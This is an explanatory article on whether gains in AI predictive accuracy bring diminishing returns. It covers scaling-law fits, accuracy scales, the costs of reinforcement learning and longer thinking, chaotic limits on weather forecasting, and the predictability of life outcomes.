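# Diminishing returns to predictive accuracy and real-world capability

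## The question and the measures it depends on

Predictive accuracy is how closely a system's predictions match what happens. Researchers disagree about what further gains in accuracy are worth as AI systems become more accurate within a domain. Some expect diminishing returns, where each equal gain in accuracy is worth less than the last, so a system that is nearly always right would gain little from being right slightly more often. Others hold that small gains in accuracy can greatly increase what a system can do. The answer affects how fast AI could improve once AI systems do much of the research on AI.

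Suppose a forecaster who predicts each evening whether it will rain the next day improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy. Over a thousand days, correct forecasts rise from 990 to 999, a gain of less than 1%, while wrong forecasts fall from ten to one, a tenfold improvement. A commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella gains almost nothing from the change. A builder who loses a day's work whenever rain comes without warning loses 90% fewer days, but that still saves only nine days in a thousand.

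Engineers who run online services meet the same ambiguity when they set reliability targets. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook for these engineers, counts each extra nine (from 99.9% to 99.99%, say) as a tenfold improvement. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day may fail 2,500 at 99.9% but only 250 at 99.99%. Yet for a service with $1 million in revenue, the chapter values that step at $900, because the share of successful requests rises by only 0.09 percentage points. This calculation assumes that every request is worth the same and that a failure loses only the value of that request. Some failures are far worse, such as a contacts application showing one user's private contacts to another, which may justify shutting down the whole service.

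### From resources to faster progress

Money spent on an AI system affects the world through several steps. It pays for resources, chiefly computing power and data, which improve the system's accuracy. Greater accuracy increases real-world capability, which is what the system can bring about outside a test. Once people put the system to work, that capability produces results such as income, finished projects and discoveries. These results may in turn speed up AI progress, if the work is AI research or pays for more of it.

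Each link has its own curve, and people often mistake a claim about one for a claim about another. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or computing power, but they don't measure the value of reducing that error. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described two links with opposite curves in the 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources. He also wrote that the social and economic value of equal gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

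Whether returns to spending diminish depends heavily on the second claim. Suppose that ability *a* is the logarithm of resources *R*, and that value *V* grows exponentially with ability, as *V* = e^(*ka*). Then *V* = *R*^*k*. If *k* is 1, doubling the resources doubles the value, even though each doubling adds the same small amount of ability. If *k* is one half, doubling the resources raises the value by only about 41%, so returns to spending diminish. If value grows faster than exponentially with ability, as Altman claims, returns to spending would eventually increase. The logarithm in the first link is compatible with all of these outcomes, so deciding between them requires evidence about the later links.

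The last link connects the question to takeoff speed, which is how fast AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, whereas Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. When AI systems do AI research, each improvement helps produce the next, and the size of the next one depends on the returns along the whole chain. Progress can accelerate if those returns hold up, but if they fall steeply, each improvement contributes less to the next.

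### Four scales for the same record

Before anyone can say that returns diminish, they have to say on which scale they measure accuracy. Four scales are in common use.

The share correct is the fraction of predictions that are right, and the error rate is the fraction that are wrong. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and lower is better. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong.

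The table below shows four forecasting records on each scale. It assumes yes-or-no questions and a forecaster whose stated confidence matches their accuracy, so someone who is right 90% of the time gives the favoured answer a probability of 90%. That forecaster's loss is 0.15 bits when right and 3.32 bits when wrong, which averages to 0.47 bits.

| Share correct | Error rate | Log loss (bits) | Log-odds (base 10) |
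|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.081 | 2.00 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.011 | 3.00 |

The same progress looks different depending on the column. The share correct rises by 40 percentage points, then 9, then 0.9, which looks like diminishing returns. The log-odds rise by about one each time, which looks like steady progress. Log loss falls by 0.53, 0.39 and 0.07 bits, so its improvement also slows, but later than that of the share correct. The error rate can fit either pattern, because it falls by fewer percentage points each time, but the last two steps each divide it by ten.

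Developers train language models to reduce log loss. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) treats the part of the loss that training can remove as roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right token (a word or piece of a word). When errors are rare, this part of the loss almost equals the error rate if it is measured in nats, which use the natural logarithm where bits use base 2. For example, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01005 nats and an error rate of 0.01. That loss equals 0.0145 bits, which is less than the 0.081 bits in the table because the forecaster in the table is sometimes confidently wrong. Real text also has some irreducible error, which remains however good the predictor is, so total log loss levels off above zero.

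Near the top of the range, each additional unit of log-odds adds another nine to the share correct, as in the step from 99% to 99.9%. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who spent five years at Tesla, described progress there as a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. He said that every nine takes the same amount of work and that those five years yielded perhaps two or three. A plot of the share correct over such a period would become almost flat even though the engineers progressed at a steady pace.

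At the bottom of the range, a system that climbs from 0.1% to 1% to 10% also gains about one unit of log-odds at each step, but its share correct multiplies by ten. Steady progress in log-odds therefore produces an S-shaped curve in the share correct, which rises slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top. An observer tracking the share correct could report an acceleration and then a plateau even though the pace in log-odds had stayed the same.

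The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index of general AI ability, assuming that a model's score on each test follows this S-curve as its underlying capability rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical method, which places model capability and test difficulty on one scale. On a test of standard steepness, moving from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% each counts as one unit, because each adds the same log-odds. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures on scales of this kind or on logarithmic ones. Three showed progress speeding up, with a trend two to three times faster for models trained to reason at length before answering, and the fourth showed no change of pace. The three that showed acceleration all draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers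 have concentrated their training.

Even so, equal steps in log-odds need not be equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects that the index's even spacing comes from the curve the statisticians chose, and that a different curve could fit the scores just as well. Lewis also suggests that newer tests may separate models more finely than older ones, which would bend the trend upwards even if models were not improving any faster.

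The same essay gives an example in which the choice of axis determines how large an advance appears. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. If minutes measured capability, that update would be a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, it is about 1.3 doublings. Lewis finds that a doubling corresponds to about six percentage points on METR's raw test score, so the update is a modest step on that scale.

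Another weakness of scores that count completed tasks is that the size of the gap between two scores has no fixed meaning, even if the scores can rank models, at least loosely. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model's score could jump 20 points because the model had become much better at mathematics, or because it had picked up one trick that solves 60 similar problems.

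### Why a score with a ceiling must flatten

One form of diminishing returns follows mathematically from how the score is defined. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a general proof. It assumes a fixed set of tasks, each with a fixed probability of coming up, and a series of ever larger systems, each able to solve every task that the smaller ones could. Let *U*(*n*) be the probability that system *n* can solve a task drawn at random. *U*(*n*) never falls and cannot exceed one, so the gains from one system to the next add up to at most one. If the series is endless, the gains must therefore shrink towards zero. For example, at most ten steps can add ten percentage points each, and at most a thousand can add a tenth of a point each.

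The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the phrase "diminishing returns" suggests. It concerns the long run and gives no rate, so a series of systems could gain a hundredth of a point at each of fifty steps and then thirty points at the next. Majumdar bounds the size of each gain only for one idealised predictor that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. The theorem also doesn't specify the resources each step requires.

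More important, *U*(*n*) weights tasks by how often they come up, not by what they are worth. Discovering a drug may be a rare task that adds very little to a system's solved share but is worth a great deal to the world. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, for which the last fraction of a per cent may be all that counts, with scientific discovery, where even a low success rate could be transformative. *U*(*n*) also assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but people find new uses for systems that have mastered the old ones. Majumdar leaves changing task environments to future work. Makers of AI tests already move to harder problems when a test saturates. The leading models' scores are then close to the test's ceiling and, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes, the variation between them disappears.

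A capped score can also have an uncapped counterpart that describes the same performance. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with games. In a common model of competition, a player's chance of winning is that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Against an opponent of strength 1, a player of strength 9 wins 90% of games, one of strength 99 wins 99%, and one of strength 999 wins 99.9%. The win rate approaches 100% while strength can grow without limit, at least in a game without draws. For beating people at chess, the capped score is the relevant measure, because a cheap smartphone can already defeat a world champion and a stronger engine adds nothing. When two engines play each other, the extra strength may decide the result.

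The same paper examines whether a developer who multiplies spending every year stays ahead of one on a constant budget when both benefit from better hardware and methods. The gap between them eventually closes on any score with a ceiling. On a measure without a ceiling, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which rises by a constant amount each time computing power is squared.

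The right kind of measure depends on the job. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same AI coding agents. One has to check the code every few hours and wants the work between checks to be right. Once it nearly always is, a better model helps little. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable risk of failure, and keeps benefiting as errors become rarer. A model can therefore keep getting more useful even as its test score approaches the maximum. But steady gains on an uncapped measure don't guarantee steady gains in usefulness either. An accuracy of 99.9% can be rewritten as three nines, but for someone selling insurance at a fixed price, the third nine may be worth only a tenth as much as the second.

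## Why each gain in accuracy costs more than the last

Researchers have measured how accuracy depends on resources more closely than any later link in the chain. When developers train larger language models on more text, log loss falls along a smooth curve that gets steadily flatter. The curve is regular enough that developers can plan very expensive training runs around it.

### The standard formula and its correction

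Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) proposed the most widely used formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *L* is the loss in nats per token, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the irreducible error, below which the loss cannot fall. The second term is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, even with perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

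Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406.4, *B* at 410.7, *α* at 0.34 and *β* at 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports that these values fit poorly to 240 of the data points, recovered from a graph in the original paper. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and their paper had rounded the exponents too coarsely. The corrected values are 1.82 for *E*, 482 for *A*, 2,085 for *B*, 0.35 for *α* and 0.37 for *β*.

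The original paper's practical advice, to increase model size and data in equal proportion, still holds. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit implies roughly the same ratio, whereas their faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice remained valid when the analysis changed in various ways.

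The correction makes a bigger difference to how much further the loss can fall. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.23 nats above the floor by the original formula, but only about 0.16 by the corrected one. The table below applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla and to imaginary successors. Each successor has ten times the parameters and data of the model before it, which takes about 100 times the computing power.

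| Computing power (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss (nats per token) | Loss above the floor | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 | |
| 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 1.848 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.831 | 0.013 | 0.017 |

Each step uses 100 times as much computing power as the last and reduces the loss by less than half as many nats. But each step removes the same proportion, about 56%, of the loss that training can still remove.

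### Ord's millionfold example

An older fit suggests that each gain requires far more resources. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) described loss as a power law with no floor. Loss scaled as computing power to the power −0.050, parameters to the power −0.076 and data to the power −0.095. Doubling the computing power therefore cuts the loss by 3.4%, since 2^−0.05 is 0.966. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or 1,048,576 times as much computing power.

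In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord defines accuracy as the inverse of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. On Kaplan and colleagues' graph, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times the computing power. By this measure, the computing power required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needed grew that steeply.

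The arithmetic is right, but the inverse of the total loss is a poor measure of accuracy. Loss is logarithmic, so a fall from 6 to 3 nats raises the typical probability that a model gives to the right token from 0.25% to 5%. This is a twentyfold rise, but only a doubling by Ord's measure. The measure makes more sense when errors are rare and none of the loss is irreducible. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 nats then raises the probability from 98% to 99%, so doubling the inverse of the loss halves the errors.

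The loss on real text has a floor. If that floor is 1.82 nats, the inverse of the loss can never exceed 0.55, and Chinchilla already reaches 0.51. No amount of computing power could then halve Chinchilla's total loss, so even the millionfold increase in Ord's example is too optimistic on that measure. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that their curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

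Subtracting *E* first gives a much milder result. Lu (2026) sets out the derivation in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*. Training takes computing power *C* roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. If developers divide that computing power between size and data in the best way, the formula reduces to *L* = *E* + *K*/*C*^*κ*, where *K* is a constant and *κ* = *αβ*/(*α* + *β*). The corrected exponents make *κ* about 0.178. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) obtained 0.16 from the same data by a method that doesn't assume Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/*κ*) times as much computing power, or about 50 to 76 times as much.

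Part of the gap between 50 and a million comes from leaving out the floor, *E*. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted six models from one family without it, the estimated exponent fell by almost half. Ord also observes that Hoffmann and colleagues' losses bend away from a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and infers that costs grow even faster than a power law. This is true for the total loss, but a constant floor would produce the same bend even if the loss above it followed a power law.

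Similar curves appear outside text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found power laws above a fitted floor in several domains, including images and video. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that adding a constant fit the bend in the curve for models that predict how road users will move, which are used in self-driving cars. It did not settle whether the constant reflected real unpredictability or some other limit.

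All these calculations are uncertain because nobody can observe *E* directly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolated from publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, for predictions based on 512 bytes of context. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638, so by this estimate only about 7% of its loss could still be removed. But such data constrain forecasts only loosely, as Mlodozeniec and Frei showed in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). For four published sets of training runs, they found curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fitting procedure did. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. The estimate of 50 to 76 times should therefore have wide error bars, especially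 for models much larger than Chinchilla.

### Where the power laws come from

One family of theories is based on the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways examples can vary. A model has to fill the gaps between the examples it has seen. Halving those gaps takes twice as many examples if they lie along a line, four times as many if they lie on a surface, and 1,024 (2^10) times as many in ten dimensions. Error shrinks with the gaps, so it falls as a power of the amount of data, with a smaller exponent when the data have more dimensions.

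Another explanation is that models learn skills in order of how often they are useful. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) treats text as a collection of patterns, a few very common and most rare. Suppose the *k*-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^1.5, an exponent chosen only for illustration. After a model has learned the first *n* patterns, the combined frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, so the model must learn four times as many patterns to halve it. The rarest of these is only an eighth as common as the *n*-th pattern, so the model needs about eight times as much text to see it equally often. If the remaining loss halves when the data grows eightfold, the exponent is one third, not far from the fitted 0.37.

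If this second theory is right, a late reduction in loss may be tiny because the skill behind it is rare rather than unimportant. Learning to check a difficult proof, for example, would barely change a model's average loss on ordinary text.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from measurements of the text itself. Words far apart are only weakly correlated, and a model needs more data to distinguish a weak correlation from chance. More data therefore lets a model use words from further back, but these words remove less and less uncertainty about the next word. If correlations fall as distance to the power −*b*, and the removable uncertainty falls as the length of usable context to the power −*g*, then the loss above the floor falls as the amount of data to the power −*g*/(2*b*). With no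 parameters fitted to the loss curves, the prediction closely matched training runs with two types of model on short children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

None of these accounts covers every case. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models to predict random walks on a randomly connected network. The data contained no power laws, but the loss still followed one. They also note that text consists of separate symbols, with no obvious smooth surface for the dimension theory to describe. Their experiments suggest that the exponent depends on the complexity of the data. The exponent for model size fell from about 0.98 for text generated from simple word-pair statistics to 0.5 for more realistic text generated by small language models.

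### Whether better methods change the exponent

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less computing power. Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI that such improvements cut the required computing power about threefold each year. They lower the constant in the formula but do not change the exponent. A threefold reduction would lower Ord's factor of a million to about 350,000, whereas doubling the exponent from 0.05 to 0.10 would lower it to 1,024.

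Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary improvements don't change the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's proportions hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory supports this, since its exponent depends on the text and not on the model's design. However, they assume that a model quickly learns whatever its usable context allows, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and older statistical methods. A sufficiently different design could therefore have a different exponent.

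There are some early signs that new methods can make loss fall faster with scale. Barkeshli and colleagues found that setting a network's initial values and learning rates differently raised the exponent for model size from about 0.35 to 0.5. Halving that part of the loss would then take four times the parameters instead of about seven. They call the result preliminary, and it comes from networks of only two and four layers. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite work in which careful selection of training examples made error fall faster than a power law. Ord adds that people learn to reason without reading an internet's worth of text, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. So far, though, better methods have mostly reduced the resources needed to reach a given loss without making the curve steeper.

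### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Since late 2024, developers have also improved models in two other ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass a check. The other is letting a finished model write out more reasoning before it answers.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring the first route for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The share of problems that a model solved followed an S-curve:

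share solved = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*s*)

Here *C* is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, *M* is the amount that yields half the total gain, and *s* sets the steepness. When *C* is large, the shortfall from the ceiling is roughly proportional to 1/*C*^*s*, so the top of the curve has the same form as the law for loss. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours closely predicted the second half.

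In reinforcement learning, most changes of method affected only how quickly a model approached its accuracy ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares how much more thinking or reinforcement learning a model needs to become more accurate, mainly using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Going from 20% to 80% correct on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, typically took about 100 times as much thinking or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

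These figures look less extreme on the odds scale. A rise from 20% to 80% takes the odds of success from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold increase. The odds therefore grow roughly as the 0.6 power of the amount of thinking and the 0.3 power of the amount of reinforcement learning. Doubling the odds takes about three times as much thinking or ten times as much reinforcement learning. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer thinking every time the model is used.

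Ord also made what he called an educated guess at what it would take to match the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next. Each generation had used about 100 times as much computing power as the last for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. A similar improvement, he estimated, would take about 1,000 times as much thinking or a million times as much reinforcement learning. Scaling up reinforcement learning had added little to the total cost of training only because it started so small. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the pre-training budget adds about 9% to the total, but once the two budgets are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that the cheap gains were nearly over.

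The estimate is based on a few charts, some with no numbers on the horizontal axis. A commenter on Ord's essay objected that comparisons between released models mix the effects of several changes. The commenter also pointed out that developers can train new models on the best results of long thinking, which gives those models a lasting ability that would otherwise require long thinking at every use.

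*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning often raised a model's success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. In those cases, the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it used rarer approaches less. On a planning task where the original model seldom succeeded, both measures rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024.

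*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower pre-training loss performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. A small reduction in pre-training loss can therefore increase the share of hard problems that a model solves.

### Steady progress from exponential inputs

The pattern is older than language models. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that exponential growth in computing power went with roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration.

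The meaning of a linear gain depends on the scale. Chess ratings work like log-odds, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds by ten, and Go players can be rated in the same way. When a player's rating rises steadily, their odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration have no opponent on which to base such a scale, and the value of a steady gain in these fields depends on how people use the forecasts, protein structures or surveys.

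These results also suggest why progress can feel fast despite poor returns. If inputs grow exponentially, even steeply diminishing returns to resources can produce steady improvement over time. Ord calls AI progress impressive as a function of time even if it is unimpressive as a function of resources. By the Epoch AI estimates in his essay, the computing power used in training had grown about fourfold a year and better methods had added a threefold yearly gain, so effective computing power had grown about twelvefold a year. With *κ* at 0.178, the loss above the floor would then fall by 36% a year and halve about every 19 months. Where that loss behaves like an error rate, the log-odds of success would rise steadily. None of the four measures of AI capability that Epoch AI examined in 2026 showed a slowdown.

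*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) shows how strongly such forecasts depend on continued gains in efficiency. Lu calculated how long it would take to cut a model's loss by 32% on a constant supply of electricity, using a scaling exponent of 0.048 and no floor on the loss. It would take about 3,000 years with no gains in efficiency, about 20 years if efficiency doubled every two years, as transistor density historically did, and about six years if it doubled every six months.

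Growth in computing power is harder to sustain than improvement in methods. If computing power grows fourfold every year, it grows a millionfold in ten years. At constant prices, a training run that cost $100 million would then cost $100 trillion, close to the annual output of the world economy. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost, but Ord lists further limits in electricity, chip manufacturing and the supply of training text. For reinforcement learning, he considers a millionfold increase over xAI's Grok 4, which used a data centre with 200,000 chips. He calculates that this would require replacing each of those chips with five data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity for the training run. If computing power stopped growing while methods kept improving at the same rate, the loss above the floor would halve every three and a half years instead of every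 19 months. It may fall even more slowly, because researchers need computing power to find and test better methods.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord expected growing computing power to contribute roughly half as much to AI progress as it had before, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027. He allowed that new methods might take over as the gains from old ones levelled off, so that a series of S-curves would form a longer rise. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking had already taken over in this way once, when the practical gains from pre-training slowed.

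Money is the limit that depends most on the later links. OpenAI has published charts in which its computing power and revenue both roughly triple each year, and argues that each drives the other. Ord doubts that more computing power raises revenue proportionally, and thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much computing power the company can afford. On either view, spending can keep growing exponentially only while customers and investors find the gains in accuracy worth paying for.

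## How far the world can be predicted at all

Forecasts of real-world events have an irreducible error, like the term *E* in the scaling laws for text. It depends on what forecasters can observe, how far ahead they are predicting and how fast small uncertainties grow. If human experts are already close to that limit, better AI predictors will predict little that people cannot, but if experts are far from it, accuracy could rise much further before it levels off.

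### How chaos shortens a forecast

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially until two situations that began almost identically no longer resemble each other. The atmosphere is the best-studied example. Suppose a weather service knows today's temperatures with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast stops being useful once the error reaches 3.2 degrees. That takes five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. If better instruments halve the starting error to 0.05 degrees, the error needs one more doubling to reach 3.2 degrees, and the forecast lasts twelve days. In general:

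useful range in days = 2 × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

Each halving of the starting error adds two days to how far ahead a forecast can reach, whether it already reached ten days or forty. Measuring a thousand times more precisely halves the error about ten times, which adds about 20 days. A millionfold improvement adds about 40 days.

Reducing the starting error also requires many more measurements. If halving the error means halving the distance between measuring points in all three dimensions, the weather service needs eight times as many points for every two days it gains. Twenty extra days would then take about a billion times as many. More generally, Kaj Sotala, a researcher on long-term risks from AI, writes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a 2017 review of the limits to machine intelligence, that looking further ahead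 often requires exponentially more measurements.

Forecast errors come from the model as well as the instruments. A model simplifies the physics, which adds new errors as the forecast runs. Improving the model can lengthen a forecast without new measurements, so a field can progress faster than the formula suggests while its models are poor.

The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than the example. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster at smaller scales. An error in the position of a thundercloud can double within hours and then spread to larger weather systems. Once instruments have removed the large errors, each further halving of the error extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving adds two days and each later one adds 85% as much as the last, all the halvings together add no more than about 13 days. On Lorenz's account,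 the forecast range is finite even with a perfect model and almost perfect instruments.

### What weather forecasters have achieved

Weather services have extended the range of their forecasts by about one day per decade for forecasts three to ten days ahead, according to Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*. A six-day forecast thus became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. If errors double every two days, gaining one day means cutting the error by 29%, so the services have halved their errors about every 20 years. This linear gain in range required exponential growth in computing power, among other things, which fits the pattern that Thompson, Ge and Manso found.

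Meteorologists have long placed the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested this with detailed simulations in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) and found a similar limit. They estimated that cutting today's uncertainty in the starting conditions to a tenth would extend forecasts by up to five days. The simple doubling formula would give 6.6 days, so their result fits Lorenz's view that later improvements gain less.

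Machine-learning models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving equations for the physics, have reopened the question of how far ahead the weather can be predicted. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used one of these models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast. For two forecasts a day throughout 2020, they adjusted the estimated starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. These adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts retained some skill beyond 30 days.

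Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, since the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather. They show how well GraphCast could do with ideal starting conditions. The adjusted conditions may not have been closer to the true state of the atmosphere, because an adjustment can also cancel out a flaw in the model. Vonich and Hakim tested this by running a different machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, from the same adjusted conditions. Its error also fell, but by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days. Some of the improvement therefore came from more accurate starting conditions, but much of it seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

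In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) introduced extremely small errors into a machine-learning model and found that they did not initially grow as fast as they do in physics-based simulations. A model without that rapid early growth will make the atmosphere look predictable for much longer than it is. The two-week limit is less certain than it was, but no real forecast of day-to-day weather has exceeded it.

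Hurricane forecasts clearly had room to improve within the limit. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Weather forecasting in general had taken about a decade to gain one day. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Up to 6 September of the 2026 season, the model's predictions of storms' paths were up to 30% more accurate at five days, and its predictions of their strength were about as good. In the doubling example, cutting the error by 30% also extends the forecast by about one day.

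Hurricane forecasters had decades of experience, large computers and strong incentives to be accurate, but their forecasts were still some way short of the accuracy their data allowed. Their progress had been slow, much as it would have been if they were nearing the limit of what can be predicted.

### Predicting what happens to people

Predictions of human lives, for which no one has equations, have a much worse record. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes with good data and modern methods. The data came from a long-running American study that had followed 4,242 families since the birth of a child. Entrants had up to 12,942 pieces of information about each family from birth to age nine, and had to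 predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. The organisers gave entrants the outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

160 teams submitted predictions. The best predictions explained about 20% of the variance in material hardship and in grades, but only about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. Variance explained is the reduction in squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. Because the errors are squared, explaining 20% of the variance makes the typical error about 11% smaller, and explaining 5% makes it about 2.5% smaller.

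The organisers also built a simple statistical model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome (or something close to it) measured at age nine. The best of the 160 entries was only slightly more accurate. The size of the errors depended mostly on the family and little on the team's method, and a family that one team found hard to predict was usually hard for the others.

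That pattern suggests that the teams had extracted most of the predictive information in this data set, but it doesn't establish that the lives themselves were unpredictable. A few thousand families are a small sample for learning how thousands of variables interact, and a survey misses much of what happens to a family, including everything after the last interview. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They separated irreducible error from error due to learning on limited data, and concluded that researchers should expect much unpredictability in such tasks even with complex algorithms and large data sets.

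However, irreducible error depends on the information available, so new kinds of data can lower it. Sotala mentions computer models that judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. A questionnaire given every few years doesn't collect comparable data.

### The claim that experts are near the ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the idea of irreducible error to what AI could achieve. They think there are few real-world tasks in which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. In many other tasks, they argue, chance limits performance, and trained people are already close to that limit.

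They offer forecasting and persuasion as test cases. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In an interview with EFF, a digital-rights group, Narayanan doubted for a similar reason that AI will write much better than professionals. He said that it is unclear what better writing would mean, and that no magic text could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe.

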